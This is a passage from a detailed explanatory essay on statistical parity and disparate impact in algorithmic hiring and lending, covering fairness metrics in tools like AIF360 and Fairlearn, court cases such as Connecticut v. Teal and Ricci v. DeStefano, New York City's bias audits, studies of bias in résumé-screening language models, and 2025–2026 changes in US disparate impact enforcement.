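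In the other counterexample, drones rescue people after a flood. One group lives mostly in the city, where a drone is far more likely to find someone it can save, and the other lives mostly in the suburbs. Saving as many lives as possible gives the city group perhaps ten times the suburban group's chance of rescue. Everyone needs rescue equally, so Hertweck and colleagues think fairness favours more equal rates of rescue, even if no injustice led the groups to live where they do. They concede that this example is weaker and that rescuers should balance equal chances against the number of lives saved.

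The two cases differ in that rescue benefits everyone who receives it, while the therapy benefits only some. Jobs and loans fall between them. Most applicants want a job even if they are not the best candidates, but a loan can harm someone who is unlikely to repay it, as in Liu and colleagues' model. The case for parity is therefore stronger when the people selected would benefit about equally, and weakens as more of them would be harmed.

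Showing that a difference is unjust also does not establish who should correct it, or how. If group 2 has fewer qualified nurses because of bad schools, a hospital that responds by hiring unqualified nurses gives its patients worse care. Training programmes or better schools could address the same injustice. The argument for parity is stronger if the people selected can learn the job, or if getting a job now will improve the group's qualifications later.

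### Which differences to remove

A causal approach can keep some differences between groups and remove others. Criteria that use only outcomes, groups and predictions cannot do this reliably, as Hardt and colleagues themselves showed. They constructed two situations with exactly the same statistics. In one, the most accurate score uses a feature such as the language people speak at home, which helps only because it reveals their group. In the other, the most accurate score uses wealth, which directly affects whether people repay. Using wealth looks more defensible than using language, which looks like profiling, but neither parity nor equalized odds can distinguish the two situations.

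*Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023), by Plečko and Bareinboim, divides the difference in predictions between groups according to its causes. A direct effect occurs when race itself changes the prediction. An indirect effect works through something that race influences, such as prior convictions. A spurious effect comes from factors associated with race but not caused by it, which might include age.

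The next step is to decide which of these effects are a business necessity, the standard that *Griggs* set for employers. The predictor may keep the necessary effects but must remove the others. If none is necessary, the result is statistical parity. If all are, the predictor should satisfy predictive parity, a calibration-type requirement. Most cases fall between these extremes, so the approach treats the two criteria as suited to different circumstances.

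Plečko and Bareinboim apply this to the Broward County data. They imagine a court that accepts the spurious effect as necessary but rejects the direct and indirect effects. Northpointe's predictions fail this test. Plečko and Bareinboim train a predictor to pass it. Their predictor does pass, and it is also closer to statistical parity than Northpointe's.

The approach needs a correct account of what causes what, and statistics alone are usually not enough to establish one. If race affects where people live, for example, a gap that comes from home addresses is an indirect effect. If something else explains both race and address, the gap is spurious, and this court would allow it. The court must also decide what counts as necessary. Prior convictions help to predict reoffending, but they may partly reflect heavier policing of Black neighbourhoods. The court will keep much of the gap between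 the groups if it accepts them, and will require predictions closer to parity if it doesn't.

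## 2018 to 2022: many names for one criterion, and how it differs from disparate impact

By 2018 researchers had proposed more than twenty definitions of fairness for algorithms, some with several names. Statistical parity had at least six. One of those names, "disparate impact", already referred to a legal claim, so programmers could easily mistake calculating the criterion for applying the legal test.

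### Putting the definitions in order

Verma and Rubin (2018), in *Fairness Definitions Explained*, collected the best-known definitions and applied most of them to the same program, which they trained on German credit records to predict whether applicants had good or bad credit. They compared married and divorced men with married and divorced women. The program predicted good credit for 81% of the men and 75% of the women, so they concluded that it violated statistical parity. But it correctly predicted good credit for 86% of the people in each group who had it, which satisfies equal opportunity.

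Verma and Rubin explain the two results by base rates, since a larger share of the men had good credit. Their other figures suggest that the main cause was the program's errors on people with bad credit. The reported rates imply that about 69% of the men and 65% of the women had good credit, which accounts for only about 1 point of the 6-point gap between them. The other 5 points arise because the program wrongly predicted good credit for 70% of the men with bad credit, compared with 55% of such women.

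Verma and Rubin also compared men and women with similar loans, credit histories, jobs and ages. The rates were 46% and 49%, and they considered the difference too small to matter. They never stated a tolerance, so it is unclear why a 3-point gap passes and a 6-point gap fails.

Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, complained of "wildly inconsistent terminology" and sorted the definitions by the information they use. They classed statistical parity as one of the "equal decision measures", which ignore the true outcome. Ignoring the outcome can make sense when everyone would prefer the same decision, such as release from jail, or when nobody can measure the outcome well. A judge who detains someone never learns whether that person would have committed a crime if released.

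Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan offer the simplest scheme. As Hertweck and colleagues explain, most statistical criteria are closely related to independence, separation or sufficiency. Separation is another name for equalized odds. The table applies all three to the employer in the running example.

| Family | What must be equal | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Share of all applicants selected | 40% | 25% |
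| Separation | Share of qualified applicants selected | 70% | 60% |
| | Share of unqualified applicants selected | 10% | 10% |
| Sufficiency | Share of selected people who are qualified | 87.5% | 72% |
| | Share of rejected people who are qualified | 25% | 16% |

The employer fails all three. Statistical parity is independence itself, while equal opportunity is half of separation.

Statistical parity and equalized odds belong to different families, and neither implies the other, so neither is stricter. A perfect predictor, for example, satisfies equalized odds but violates parity whenever base rates differ between groups. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics*, the guide to a fairness package that began at Microsoft, nevertheless describes equalized odds as stricter than statistical parity.

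### The names and what they refer to

Software has added more names. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, compared the terms in seven fairness tools and found six terms for roughly the same ratio. The table below gives a source for each name and figures for the running example, with group 2 as the disadvantaged group.

| Name | Source | Relation to statistical parity |
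|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Fairlearn | Same |
| Independence | Hertweck and colleagues | Same, at zero tolerance |
| Group fairness, in its narrow sense | Verma and Rubin | Same |
| Equal acceptance rate | Verma and Rubin | Same, for yes-or-no decisions |
| Benchmarking | Verma and Rubin | Same, for yes-or-no decisions |
| Discrimination score | Kamiran and Calders | Measure: favoured group's rate minus the other's, 0.15 |
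| Statistical parity difference, or mean difference | AIF360 | Measure: the same subtraction reversed, −0.15 |
| Demographic parity difference | Fairlearn | Measure: highest rate minus lowest, 0.15 |
| Impact ratio, adverse impact ratio or selection rate ratio | Watkins and colleagues | Measure: one rate divided by another, 0.625 |
| 80% rule, or p% rule for other thresholds | Watkins and colleagues | Tolerance: the ratio must be at least 0.8, or p/100 |
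| Parity in expectation (equal average predictions) | Fairlearn | Weaker for scores, same for yes-or-no decisions |
| Conditional statistical parity | Verma and Rubin | Different: neither implies the other |

Neither parity nor the conditional version in the last row implies the other, although the name suggests that the conditional version is weaker. The employer who selects by address can satisfy the conditional version without satisfying parity. An employer can also satisfy parity but violate the conditional version, by favouring group 1 in one department and group 2 in another so that the totals are equal.

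Some names also have more than one meaning. "Group fairness" usually covers every criterion that compares groups, including equalized odds, but some writers use it only for statistical parity. Friedler and colleagues described a worldview, "what you see is what you get", and wrote that group fairness mechanisms are unfair under it. Hertweck and colleagues point out that Friedler and colleagues meant only mechanisms that produce statistical parity. A reader who took the phrase in its broad sense would think the claim applied to equalized odds too.

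The meaning of "conditional demographic parity" varies even more. Mitchell and colleagues use the term for equal selection rates across groups among people who share any chosen information. Conditioning on the true outcome gives equalized odds, and conditioning on every feature except the protected attribute gives fairness through unawareness, which often leaves large gaps in selection rates.

### When the selected people mirror the applicants

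People often describe parity by saying that those selected should be representative of those who applied. As the proof for the formal definition showed, this is the same condition. For yes-or-no decisions, a formula also gives the size of any departure from it. If a group makes up a share π of the applicants and has a selection rate p, while the overall selection rate is p_all, then its share of the people selected is π × p / p_all. Dividing by π gives

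share of selected people / share of applicants = p / p_all

In the running example, group 2 makes up 29.4% of the selected people and 40% of the applicants, a ratio of 25/34, or about 0.735. This ratio is 1 for every group exactly when all the selection rates are equal.

This ratio differs from the impact ratio because it compares a group with the whole pool, which includes the group itself. Suppose the employer selects 228 people from group 1 and 112 from group 2, for rates of 38% and 28%. Group 2's share of the selected people is 0.82 times its share of the applicants, but its impact ratio is 0.74. An auditor who applied a threshold of 0.8 to the first ratio instead of the impact ratio would mistakenly pass this employer.

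A group's share of the people selected must also be compared with its share of the applicants. If group 2 made up only 20% of the city's residents, its 29% share of the people selected would look high, even though its members had a much lower chance of selection than members of group 1. In a legal case, the parties can dispute which population to use for the comparison. Watkins and colleagues give the example of women firefighters in Brooklyn, whose numbers could be compared with the population of Brooklyn or of all New York City.

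### How AIF360 and Fairlearn calculate the gap

In AIF360, IBM's fairness package, the user specifies which group is privileged. The package subtracts the privileged group's selection rate from the other group's to get the statistical parity difference, and divides the other group's rate by the privileged group's to get a ratio labeled "disparate impact". Fairlearn finds the highest and lowest selection rates itself, so the user doesn't have to specify a privileged group.

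The choice can change the answer. Fairlearn's own example has 18 people in three groups, with selection rates of 75%, 50% and 50%. Fairlearn returns a difference of 0.25 and a ratio of 0.67. An AIF360 user who compared only the second and third groups would get a difference of 0 and a ratio of 1, and would miss the gap. One who called the first group unprivileged and the second privileged would get a ratio of 1.5. (The first group has only four people, so a single different decision would produce exact parity.)

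The meaning of AIF360's "disparate impact" figure also depends on which data the user analyses. According to AIF360's source code, one version of the function divides one group's base rate in a dataset by the other's. If the employer's data recorded who was qualified, the function would return 0.30/0.50 = 0.6, which describes the applicants before the employer has selected anyone. Only the ratio for the employer's decisions, 0.625, measures a departure from statistical parity.

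Many tools add a threshold. TrustyAI's *Bias metrics* treats differences between −0.1 and 0.1 as reasonably fair and says they can be due to other factors, such as sample size. But whether chance could explain a gap depends on how many people are in each group. With 1,000 people in each group and selection rates near 50%, a gap of 9 points is about four standard errors. Like any additive tolerance, this range also allows very unequal rates when both are low, such as 10% and 1%.

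Watkins and colleagues examined seven tools, and all except Fairlearn suggested a threshold of 80%. Aequitas also applied it to false positive rates and other measures, which the US guidelines never did. Leaving the threshold out of one package has a limited effect. Watkins and colleagues found a data scientist who looked for a threshold in Fairlearn and, finding none, took the 80% from AIF360.

### How a guideline became a definition

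The legal name comes largely from Feldman and colleagues, who formally defined disparate impact in their work on repairing features. They count a dataset as having disparate impact if the minority's rate of favourable outcomes is 80% of the majority's or less.

Watkins and colleagues traced how this definition differs from the four-fifths rule. The guidelines tell federal agencies what to treat as evidence of disparate impact in employment cases. The definition treats that evidence as disparate impact itself, applies it to any decision, and reduces race, sex and ethnic group to an attribute with two values. It also compares selection rates against the majority group's rate instead of the highest group's rate.

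This last change matters when a minority has the higher rate. If the running example's rates were reversed, to 25% for group 1 and 40% for group 2, the ratio under the definition would be 40/25 = 1.6, which is not disparate impact. Under the guidelines, it would be 25/40 = 0.625, which is low enough to be flagged. Watkins and colleagues suggest dividing every group's rate by the highest and reporting the smallest result, as Fairlearn does. They also give a range for the ratio between two groups, with a lower limit of 0.8, but a slip in their formula makes the upper limit 5 instead of 1.25.

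Their main objection would remain after these corrections. Disparate impact law involves choosing a comparison population and a statistical test, hearing the employer's justification, and considering alternatives. A ratio covers only part of the first step. Courts also give more weight to tests of statistical significance than to the four-fifths rule, which Watkins and colleagues describe as neither necessary nor sufficient for a finding of disparate impact.

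*Machine learning fairness notions* wrongly says that under the EEOC's guidelines, a difference of more than 20% in the probability of acceptance is illegal. The guidelines use a ratio, and a low ratio is only evidence of adverse impact. If the 20% means 20 percentage points, this rule would clear the employer in the running example, whose gap is 15 points, even though its impact ratio is well below 0.8.

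Two employers with the running example's selection rates can be in very different legal positions. Those rates violate statistical parity and fall below the four-fifths threshold. But an employer with a well-validated test can usually defend it, as *Griggs* allows, while one that selects by address for no good reason is likely to lose a disparate impact case.

### Connecticut v. Teal

A Connecticut case involved the opposite situation, in which the final totals look good but one step may be unlawful. Four Black employees of a state welfare agency had worked as provisional supervisors for almost two years, but they failed the written test required to keep the job. They sued, arguing that the test disproportionately excluded Black candidates and was not related to the job.

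The following figures come from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982). The second row is calculated from the other two.

| Stage | Black candidates | White candidates | Black rate / white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the test | 26 of 48 (54%) | 206 of 259 (80%) | 0.68 |
| Promoted after passing | 11 of 26 (42%) | 35 of 206 (17%) | 2.5 |
| Promoted overall | 11 of 48 (23%) | 35 of 259 (14%) | 1.7 |

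The state made these promotions more than a year after the employees sued and about a month before the trial. It argued that the overall result, or "bottom line", was a complete defence because Black candidates had done better than white ones.

The Supreme Court rejected this by five votes to four. Justice William Brennan wrote that Title VII protects individual employees, so an employer cannot justify discrimination against some members of a group by treating other members well. The test had ended the four employees' chance of promotion, and promoting eleven other Black candidates did not help them. The Court did not rule the test unlawful. The state could still try to show that it measured skills a supervisor needs, and Brennan repeated that Congress meant to allow job-related tests even if they have a disparate impact.

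Justice Lewis Powell objected that the employees were being inconsistent. They had used group statistics to make their claim, so he thought the state should have been able to answer with group statistics about the whole process. This is a reasonable point about proof, and most lower courts that had considered the question agreed with him. But on that view an employer could keep a useless test indefinitely, as long as it compensated later by favouring the members of the group who passed.

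Connecticut's promotions did not satisfy statistical parity either, since the promotion rate was 9 percentage points higher for Black candidates. With 46 promotions, the closest result to parity was 7 Black and 39 white supervisors, or about 15% of each group. The Court's reasoning would also apply to that result, because 22 Black candidates would still have failed the test.

The decision also limits the federal agencies' practice of looking first at the whole hiring process. The Court noted that the agencies' guidelines cover only when the agencies themselves will act, and that a rejected applicant can still sue over a single step. If 60% of one group and 42% of another pass an employer's test, the employer may have to defend the test in court, even if later stages bring the overall ratio above 0.8.

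*Teal* also complicates Watkins and colleagues' argument that the ratio is irrelevant to a legal finding. In a footnote, the U.S. Supreme Court noted that the state did not contest the trial court's implicit finding that the test had a disparate impact under the "eighty percent rule". So judges have sometimes relied on the rule, and they too have used "disparate impact" for the gap alone, before deciding whether the employer broke the law. The computer scientists' choice of name was therefore less strange than it looks, but a programmer would still be wrong to read it as a finding that the law was broken.

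### The case for keeping the ratio as a first screen

Unlike a test for equalized odds, the impact ratio does not require true outcomes. Bargh and colleagues say this is why many legal and professional frameworks have adopted statistical parity. The ratio is also hard to dispute, since two auditors using the same records and groups will get the same number.

In *Teal* the ratio worked well as a screen. A value of 0.68 drew attention to a test that nobody had yet shown to be related to the job, and the gap was almost four standard errors, so it was unlikely to be due to chance. The next step was to ask for evidence about the test. An auditor who looked only at the final promotions would have missed the problem, which is a good reason to calculate the ratio at every stage that has records.

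This screen will flag some valid tests and miss some bad ones. Flagging a valid test is tolerable if the employer only has to produce its evidence. Because the screen can miss bad tests, a ratio above 0.8 should not end an inquiry, especially if applicants have specific complaints.

The ratio becomes much less useful when employers aim for it directly. Hertweck and colleagues cite research showing that hiring software vendors treat the four-fifths rule as a hard constraint. The employer in the running example could reach a ratio of 0.81 by moving 19 places from group 1 to group 2 and keeping the same test. The ratio would then no longer give anyone a reason to examine the test, even though the test would be no better at identifying qualified people.

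Correcting a disparity can also be illegal. Fairlearn mentions *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which the city of New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because it feared a disparate impact suit. The Supreme Court ruled that the city had violated Title VII because it had no strong evidence that it would have lost such a suit.

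## 2021 to 2026: audits, language models and the US retreat from disparate impact

In December 2021 New York City passed a law that requires some employers to publish impact ratios for their hiring software. In 2025 the federal government began to withdraw from disparate impact enforcement, arguing that judging employers by their outcomes for each race pushes them to discriminate.

### New York City's bias audits

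Local Law 144 covers software that scores, ranks or classifies candidates for jobs and promotions in the city. Since enforcement began in July 2023, an employer may use such software only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the software on them.

The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for each combination of the two, so the audit can reveal fairness gerrymandering. If the software selects people, the auditor calculates the ratios from each group's selection rate, and the employer in the running example would publish ratios of 1.00 and 0.625.

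Many programs only produce a score. For these, the auditor uses the scoring rate, the share of a group that scores above the median for everyone in the data. The city first proposed comparing average scores, which can hide unequal selection rates.

The median also has a weakness, because it describes an employer that selects half of all applicants. The scores in the table come from the earlier example of separate cut-offs and average 50 in group 1 and 45.8 in group 2.

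| Cut-off | Group 1 above it | Group 2 above it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median (48.3) | 57% | 40% | 0.71 |
| Top 34% (52.5) | 40% | 25% | 0.63 |
| Top 10% (61.4) | 13% | 6% | 0.47 |

The employer would publish 0.71 no matter how few people it hired, so a firm that interviews only the top tenth of applicants could have a much larger disparity than its audit shows.

Auditors may leave out the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. An employer may rely on an audit that pools several employers' records if the employer contributed its own records or has never used the software. Pooling can hide a gap between groups at individual employers. If one employer selects 40% of group 1 and 25% of group 2, and another with the same numbers of applicants does the reverse, the pooled rates are equal.

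Local Law 144 sets no passing value because its purpose is disclosure. According to the city's guidance, the law does not require employers to act on the results, although other anti-discrimination laws still apply. An employer with a ratio of 0.3 can comply by publishing it. Employers therefore have less reason to adjust their selections to reach 0.8, but the audits can improve hiring only if applicants, journalists or regulators act on the figures.

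Few employers have published audits. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The low numbers do not prove that the other employers broke the law, because the city's rules cover software only if it is the sole basis for a decision, outweighs every other factor or overrides human judgement. Employers decide for themselves whether their software meets this description, and outsiders can't check. A company with a low ratio also has a reason to decide that it is exempt, since the published figure could help a rejected applicant sue. The published audits are therefore a poor guide to hiring software in general.

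The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible department had received only two complaints in about two years. It had found one violation in its review of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

### Meta's housing advertisements

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, agreed in June 2022 to change how it delivers housing advertisements after the Justice Department accused it of violating the Fair Housing Act. An advertiser chooses which users are eligible to see an advertisement, but Meta's software decides which of them see it, partly by predicting who will respond, so an advertiser who wants to reach everyone can end up reaching mostly men or mostly white people.

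Under the settlement, Meta compares the people who see an advertisement with the people who were eligible to see it. Meta built a system that checks the sex and estimated race of the audience while an advertisement is running and adjusts bids to bring the audience's makeup closer to that of the eligible group. The system estimates race from surnames and addresses because most users do not state their race.

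Meta and the government agreed on limits for the end of 2023. The actual and eligible audiences had to differ by no more than 10% for 91.7% of the covered housing advertisements when compared by sex, and for 81.0% when compared by estimated race or ethnicity.

A tolerance of this kind can allow a disparity that would fall below the four-fifths threshold if it appeared in an employer's selection rates. Suppose 5,000 men and 5,000 women are eligible to see an advertisement, and it reaches 600 of the men and 400 of the women. Men are 50% of the eligible audience and 60% of the viewers, and this 10-point difference is just within the tolerance. But the advertisement reached 12% of eligible men and 8% of eligible women, a ratio of 0.67, which is below the threshold of 0.8.

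Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, identify further gaps in the terms. The settlement counts how many times an advertisement appears, so showing it to one woman ten times counts as much as showing it to ten women. Meta can also reach parity by showing the advertisement to fewer men, which does not help women looking for a home.

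Imana and colleagues tested Meta's system by buying real advertisements and found that it reduced the differences between audiences. It also raised the cost of reaching each person, so an advertiser with a fixed budget reached fewer people. They then tried a simpler method that an ordinary advertiser could use, and it reached more people in every group at a lower cost. Parity therefore did not require the extra cost, which resulted from Meta's design.

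### Language models that screen applicants

Employers now use language models, programs trained on large amounts of text, to read and rank résumés. Most studies of bias in these models change only the name on a résumé. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2025) did this with about 361,000 fictitious résumés. They randomly assigned work experience, education and skills, added names associated with a particular sex and race, and asked five models to score each candidate.

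The models gave women higher scores than men with similar qualifications, and gave Black men lower scores than white men. An and colleagues estimate that these differences would change a candidate's chance of being hired by about 1 to 3 percentage points at a given cut-off score.

A name can appear to matter more when a model must choose between two people. Rozado (2025), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, gave 22 models pairs of résumés for 70 professions, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and then swapped the names. The models chose the woman 56.9% of the time. A small preference can decide many close comparisons, so this result is compatible with a difference of a few points in ordinary screening.

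Both experiments test whether a name changes the decision when the qualifications stay the same. Neither measures statistical parity in a real applicant pool, which compares groups whose qualifications, addresses and careers may differ. The employer that selects by address would pass a name test because it never looks at names, yet its selection rates are 40% and 25%. Conversely, with average scores of 50 and 45.8, a model that added 4.2 points to every résumé with a group 2 name would achieve parity but fail the name test.

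In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025) measured selection rates on roughly 10,000 recent pairs of real candidates and jobs, using the sex and race that candidates had declared. They compared general language models with a specialised program made by their own company, Eightfold, which sells hiring software.

| | Eightfold's program | Best general models |
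|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in ranking candidates (AUC) | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Lowest impact ratio by race | 0.957 | 0.809 |
| Lowest impact ratio for combinations of race and sex | 0.906 | 0.773 |

AUC is the probability that a program ranks a randomly chosen suitable candidate above a randomly chosen unsuitable one, so guessing scores 0.5. The best general model was barely above the four-fifths threshold in comparisons by race, and fell below it for at least one combination of race and sex.

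These figures measure what Local Law 144 audits measure, but they come from a company with a commercial interest in the result. The lowest of many ratios is also sensitive to chance, especially when some groups are small. The gap does not show that the general models reacted to race, since the candidates also differed in other ways. All three studies tested models that companies have since replaced, so the studies' methods are now more useful than their exact numbers.

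### Executive Order 14281 and the Title VI rule

On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directed federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate impact rules and to begin repealing them. In a 2026 press release, the Justice Department quotes the order's claim that disparate impact creates "a near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever groups have different outcomes. That description is closer to exact statistical parity than to the law, which lets an employer defend unequal outcomes.

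On 10 December 2025, the Justice Department removed liability for unintentional disparate effects from its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act. Title VI bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money. The Office of Legal Counsel notes that Congress added disparate impact to Title VII in 1991 but never to Title VI. The Supreme Court had already ruled in 2001 that private individuals could not sue under Title VI's disparate impact regulations. Only the government could enforce them, so once an agency removes its regulation, nobody can bring this kind of claim.

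Title VII is harder for the executive branch to change because its disparate impact provisions are in the statute and rejected applicants can sue. In February 2026, EEOC chair Andrea Lucas asked the Office of Legal Counsel whether those provisions were constitutional as the agency interpreted them.

### The constitutional argument

The office answered on 9 June 2026 that they were not. It based much of its argument on *Ricci v. DeStefano*, the case in which New Haven threw out its firefighters' promotion exams. The pass rates were as follows.

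| Exam | White candidates | Black candidates | Hispanic candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captain | 16 of 25 (64%) | 3 of 8 (38%) | 3 of 8 (38%) |
| Lieutenant | 25 of 43 (58%) | 6 of 19 (32%) | 3 of 15 (20%) |

The impact ratios range from 0.34 to 0.59. The Supreme Court agreed that gaps this large met the first step of a disparate impact claim. But the city had no strong evidence that the exams were unrelated to the job or that it had refused an equally valid alternative, so discarding the results because of the candidates' race was itself illegal discrimination.

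The Office of Legal Counsel sees New Haven's choice as typical. It argues that nearly every job requirement has a disparate impact on some group, so almost any employer could face a claim. Like the Court in *Wards Cove*, the office fears that employers will select workers by race to avoid defending their tests. It concludes that the government, which may not itself discriminate by race, also may not pressure private employers to do so.

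This is why the opinion calls the EEOC's approach "a qualified racial-proportionality mandate". The mandate is qualified because an employer with unequal rates can escape it by validating its test. According to the office, the Uniform Guidelines make this very hard. An employer must document 34 "essential" items to show that scores predict performance, 19 to show that the test reproduces important parts of the job, and 25 to show that it measures a trait the job requires.

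The office also objects to measuring adverse impact. The guidelines require validation only when there is adverse impact, but an employer can't know whether there is any until it compares its results by race. According to the opinion, this brings race into the evaluation of nearly all employment practices.

To keep Title VII constitutional, the office reinterprets it as a way to detect practices that are probably intentional discrimination. It borrows this approach from *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 Supreme Court decision that similarly narrowed the Voting Rights Act. The new reading changes what each side has to prove.

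| Issue | Uniform Guidelines | Office of Legal Counsel's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Is the test job related? | The employer validates it, usually with a formal study | Courts presume that it is, and the employer needs only a reasonable business purpose |
| What caused the gap? | The employer looks for the step responsible | The applicant proves that a particular practice caused it |
| Is there a better alternative? | The employer looks for one as part of its study | The applicant proves that one exists and is equally effective, including in cost |

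If the employer in the running example used an aptitude test, the guidelines would require it to validate the test. Under the opinion, it could instead give a plausible reason for the test and wait for applicants to prove that something else would work as well. Even the employer who selects by address might succeed by saying that people who live nearby arrive on time.

Under the opinion, statistics such as selection rates can still support a claim that an employer has a pattern of intentional discrimination. The office also insists that the law protects majority and minority groups equally, so a gap that disadvantages white or male applicants counts in the same way.

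### Objections to the opinion

The worry that the guidelines push employers to choose people by race has some basis, since vendors of hiring software treat the four-fifths rule as a hard constraint. But the opinion does not estimate how many employers do this because of the guidelines, and in its main example, *Ricci*, the employer was held liable for doing it. The office replies that *Ricci* shows how strong the pressure is even when an employer would probably have won a disparate impact case.

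The new reading is hard to reconcile with *Griggs*. The opinion lists aptitude tests and high-school graduation requirements among the practices that courts should presume to be job related. The Supreme Court struck down both requirements in that case in 1971, saying that Congress was concerned with "the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation". The office answers that there was a serious risk of intentional discrimination at Duke Power, which had segregated its jobs and introduced a new test on the day Title VII took effect. This is a fair point about the company, but the Court did not base its decision on that risk.

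A presumption in the employer's favour also largely reverses the burden of persuasion that Congress put on employers in 1991. The office takes the phrase "equally effective" from *Wards Cove*, but the 1991 Act requires courts to judge alternative practices by the law as it stood on 4 June 1989, the day before that decision. The office can cite similar words in a 1988 opinion, but only four justices joined that part of it.

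Defenders of disparate impact emphasise that Congress wrote it into law. In a letter to Lucas, Representative Bobby Scott accused the EEOC of abandoning a statutory duty. The agency had taken a very different position under Charlotte Burrows, its chair from 2021 to 2025. In 2023 it told employers that the four-fifths rule could apply to hiring software, and that they could be responsible for a disparity even if another company had designed the software.

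*Ricci* also partly supports the defenders. The Court said that Title VII lets an employer consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. An employer that finds a large gap in a trial run could remove questions unrelated to the job. Nobody loses a promotion they have already earned, and the new test may identify good workers better. The 2026 opinion permits less of this, because it treats even a race-neutral change as intentional discrimination if the employer's purpose is to alter the racial balance.

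That principle would affect many of the methods computer scientists developed. An employer that trained a program to equalize selection rates by race would have a racial purpose, even if the program never saw an applicant's race. If several tests tie for most accurate, choosing the one with the smallest gap in selection rates is easier to defend, but a strict reading of the opinion could threaten this too.

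The opinion guides executive agencies but does not bind courts. The Supreme Court left the constitutional question open in *Ricci*, where Justice Antonin Scalia predicted that the Court would eventually have to decide it.

### The fate of the Uniform Guidelines

Federal agencies began to act on the opinion within weeks. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets hiring rules for the federal civil service, removed references to the Uniform Guidelines from its regulations. The change took effect on 31 July 2026, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*. Federal agencies must still use professionally developed selection procedures that are related to the job.

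The EEOC planned to go further. National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) describes ten planned changes, including withdrawing the guidelines' rules on adverse impact and validation. The agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, taking effect in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency sent the rescission to the White House for review, the latest reported step as of early December.

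The EEOC has already withdrawn related documents. In July it rescinded its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action, which had allowed employers to respond to a disparate impact with racial goals and timetables. In October it voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on applicants' criminal records (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). Screening applicants by criminal record was a standard example of disparate impact, and the June opinion had criticised the agency's advice about background checks.

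Withdrawing the guidelines does not change Title VII. The EEOC's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* acknowledges that the agency can make binding rules under Title VII only on procedure, recordkeeping and reporting. The four-fifths rule was therefore never a binding definition of discrimination. Other agencies can keep their own versions of the guidelines. The Labor Department's was still in force in June 2026, according to the eCFR's *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), although the president had revoked the executive order that gave the department much of its authority.

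The withdrawal may even hurt employers. The guidelines described how to validate a test, and courts had long accepted the method. National Law Review points out that employers will still have to defend their tests in private lawsuits, but without an official standard to follow. Courts may continue to use the old principles, so an employer that throws away its validation studies could later need them.

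### The loss of data

On 8 December 2026 the EEOC voted 2–1 to end the annual reports in which large employers give the race, ethnicity and sex of their workers in each job category. The agency had collected them since 1966. It estimated that private employers spent 5.2 million hours a year on the reports, at a cost of $273 million.

According to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026), Lucas argued that companies had used the figures to set diversity targets and then favoured women and minorities to meet them. She added that the EEOC could still demand data from a particular employer during an investigation. Kalpana Kotagal, the only Democrat on the commission, replied that ending the reports would make discrimination harder to prove. Karla Gilbride, the agency's former general counsel, said investigators had used the reports to decide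 quickly which employers to examine.

These reports, like the workforce percentages in *Wards Cove*, do not show who applied, so they could never establish whether an employer satisfied statistical parity.

A less prominent proposal would have a more direct effect by ending the guidelines' requirement that employers keep the records needed to analyse selection procedures by race, sex and ethnicity. Without such records, neither an employer nor a rejected applicant can calculate an impact ratio. An employer that expects a low ratio may prefer not to know it, although Kotagal argued, according to Seyfarth, that employers would still need demographic information for validation studies, their own assessments and state laws.

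### Private lawsuits and state law

Disparate impact claims remain available under federal and state law, as Littler's *EEOC Proposes Rescind All EEO Reporting and Recordkeeping Requirements* notes. Applicants who bring them now have to rely on their own lawyers, as the workers at Duke Power did. This is a serious obstacle, because a person rejected by a program usually knows nothing about how it treated other applicants.

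A lawsuit against Workday has overcome part of this problem. Derek Mobley sued the company, whose software many large companies use to process job applications, in 2023 after more than a hundred employers had rejected him. In May 2025 a federal judge in California allowed his age discrimination claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. The June 2026 opinion does not address disparate impact by age, which falls under a different statute and raises fewer constitutional difficulties.

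Several states have strengthened their own rules. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect and from using zip codes as a proxy for a protected group. An employer there that selects by address could therefore be liable even if it did not intend to discriminate. California's regulations on automated hiring, in force since October 2025, apply the state's disparate impact law to such software and require employers to keep the relevant data for four years. They also let courts consider whether an employer tested its software for bias.

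Colorado has prepared for the end of the federal reports. According to Littler, from July 2027 the state will require employers to keep reporting the same information, in the federal format that existed on 1 March 2026. An employer that operates in several states may find it simplest to follow the strictest rules everywhere, which would limit the practical effect of the federal changes.

### Unequal rates in European law

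The European Union's equivalent of disparate impact is indirect discrimination. A neutral rule is unlawful if it puts people of one sex or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the employer has a legitimate aim and the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. The employer's intent is irrelevant. The necessity test is stricter than the reasonable purpose that the Office of Legal Counsel would accept. Claimants can use selection rates as evidence but do not always need statistics. There is no EU-wide threshold like the four-fifths rule.

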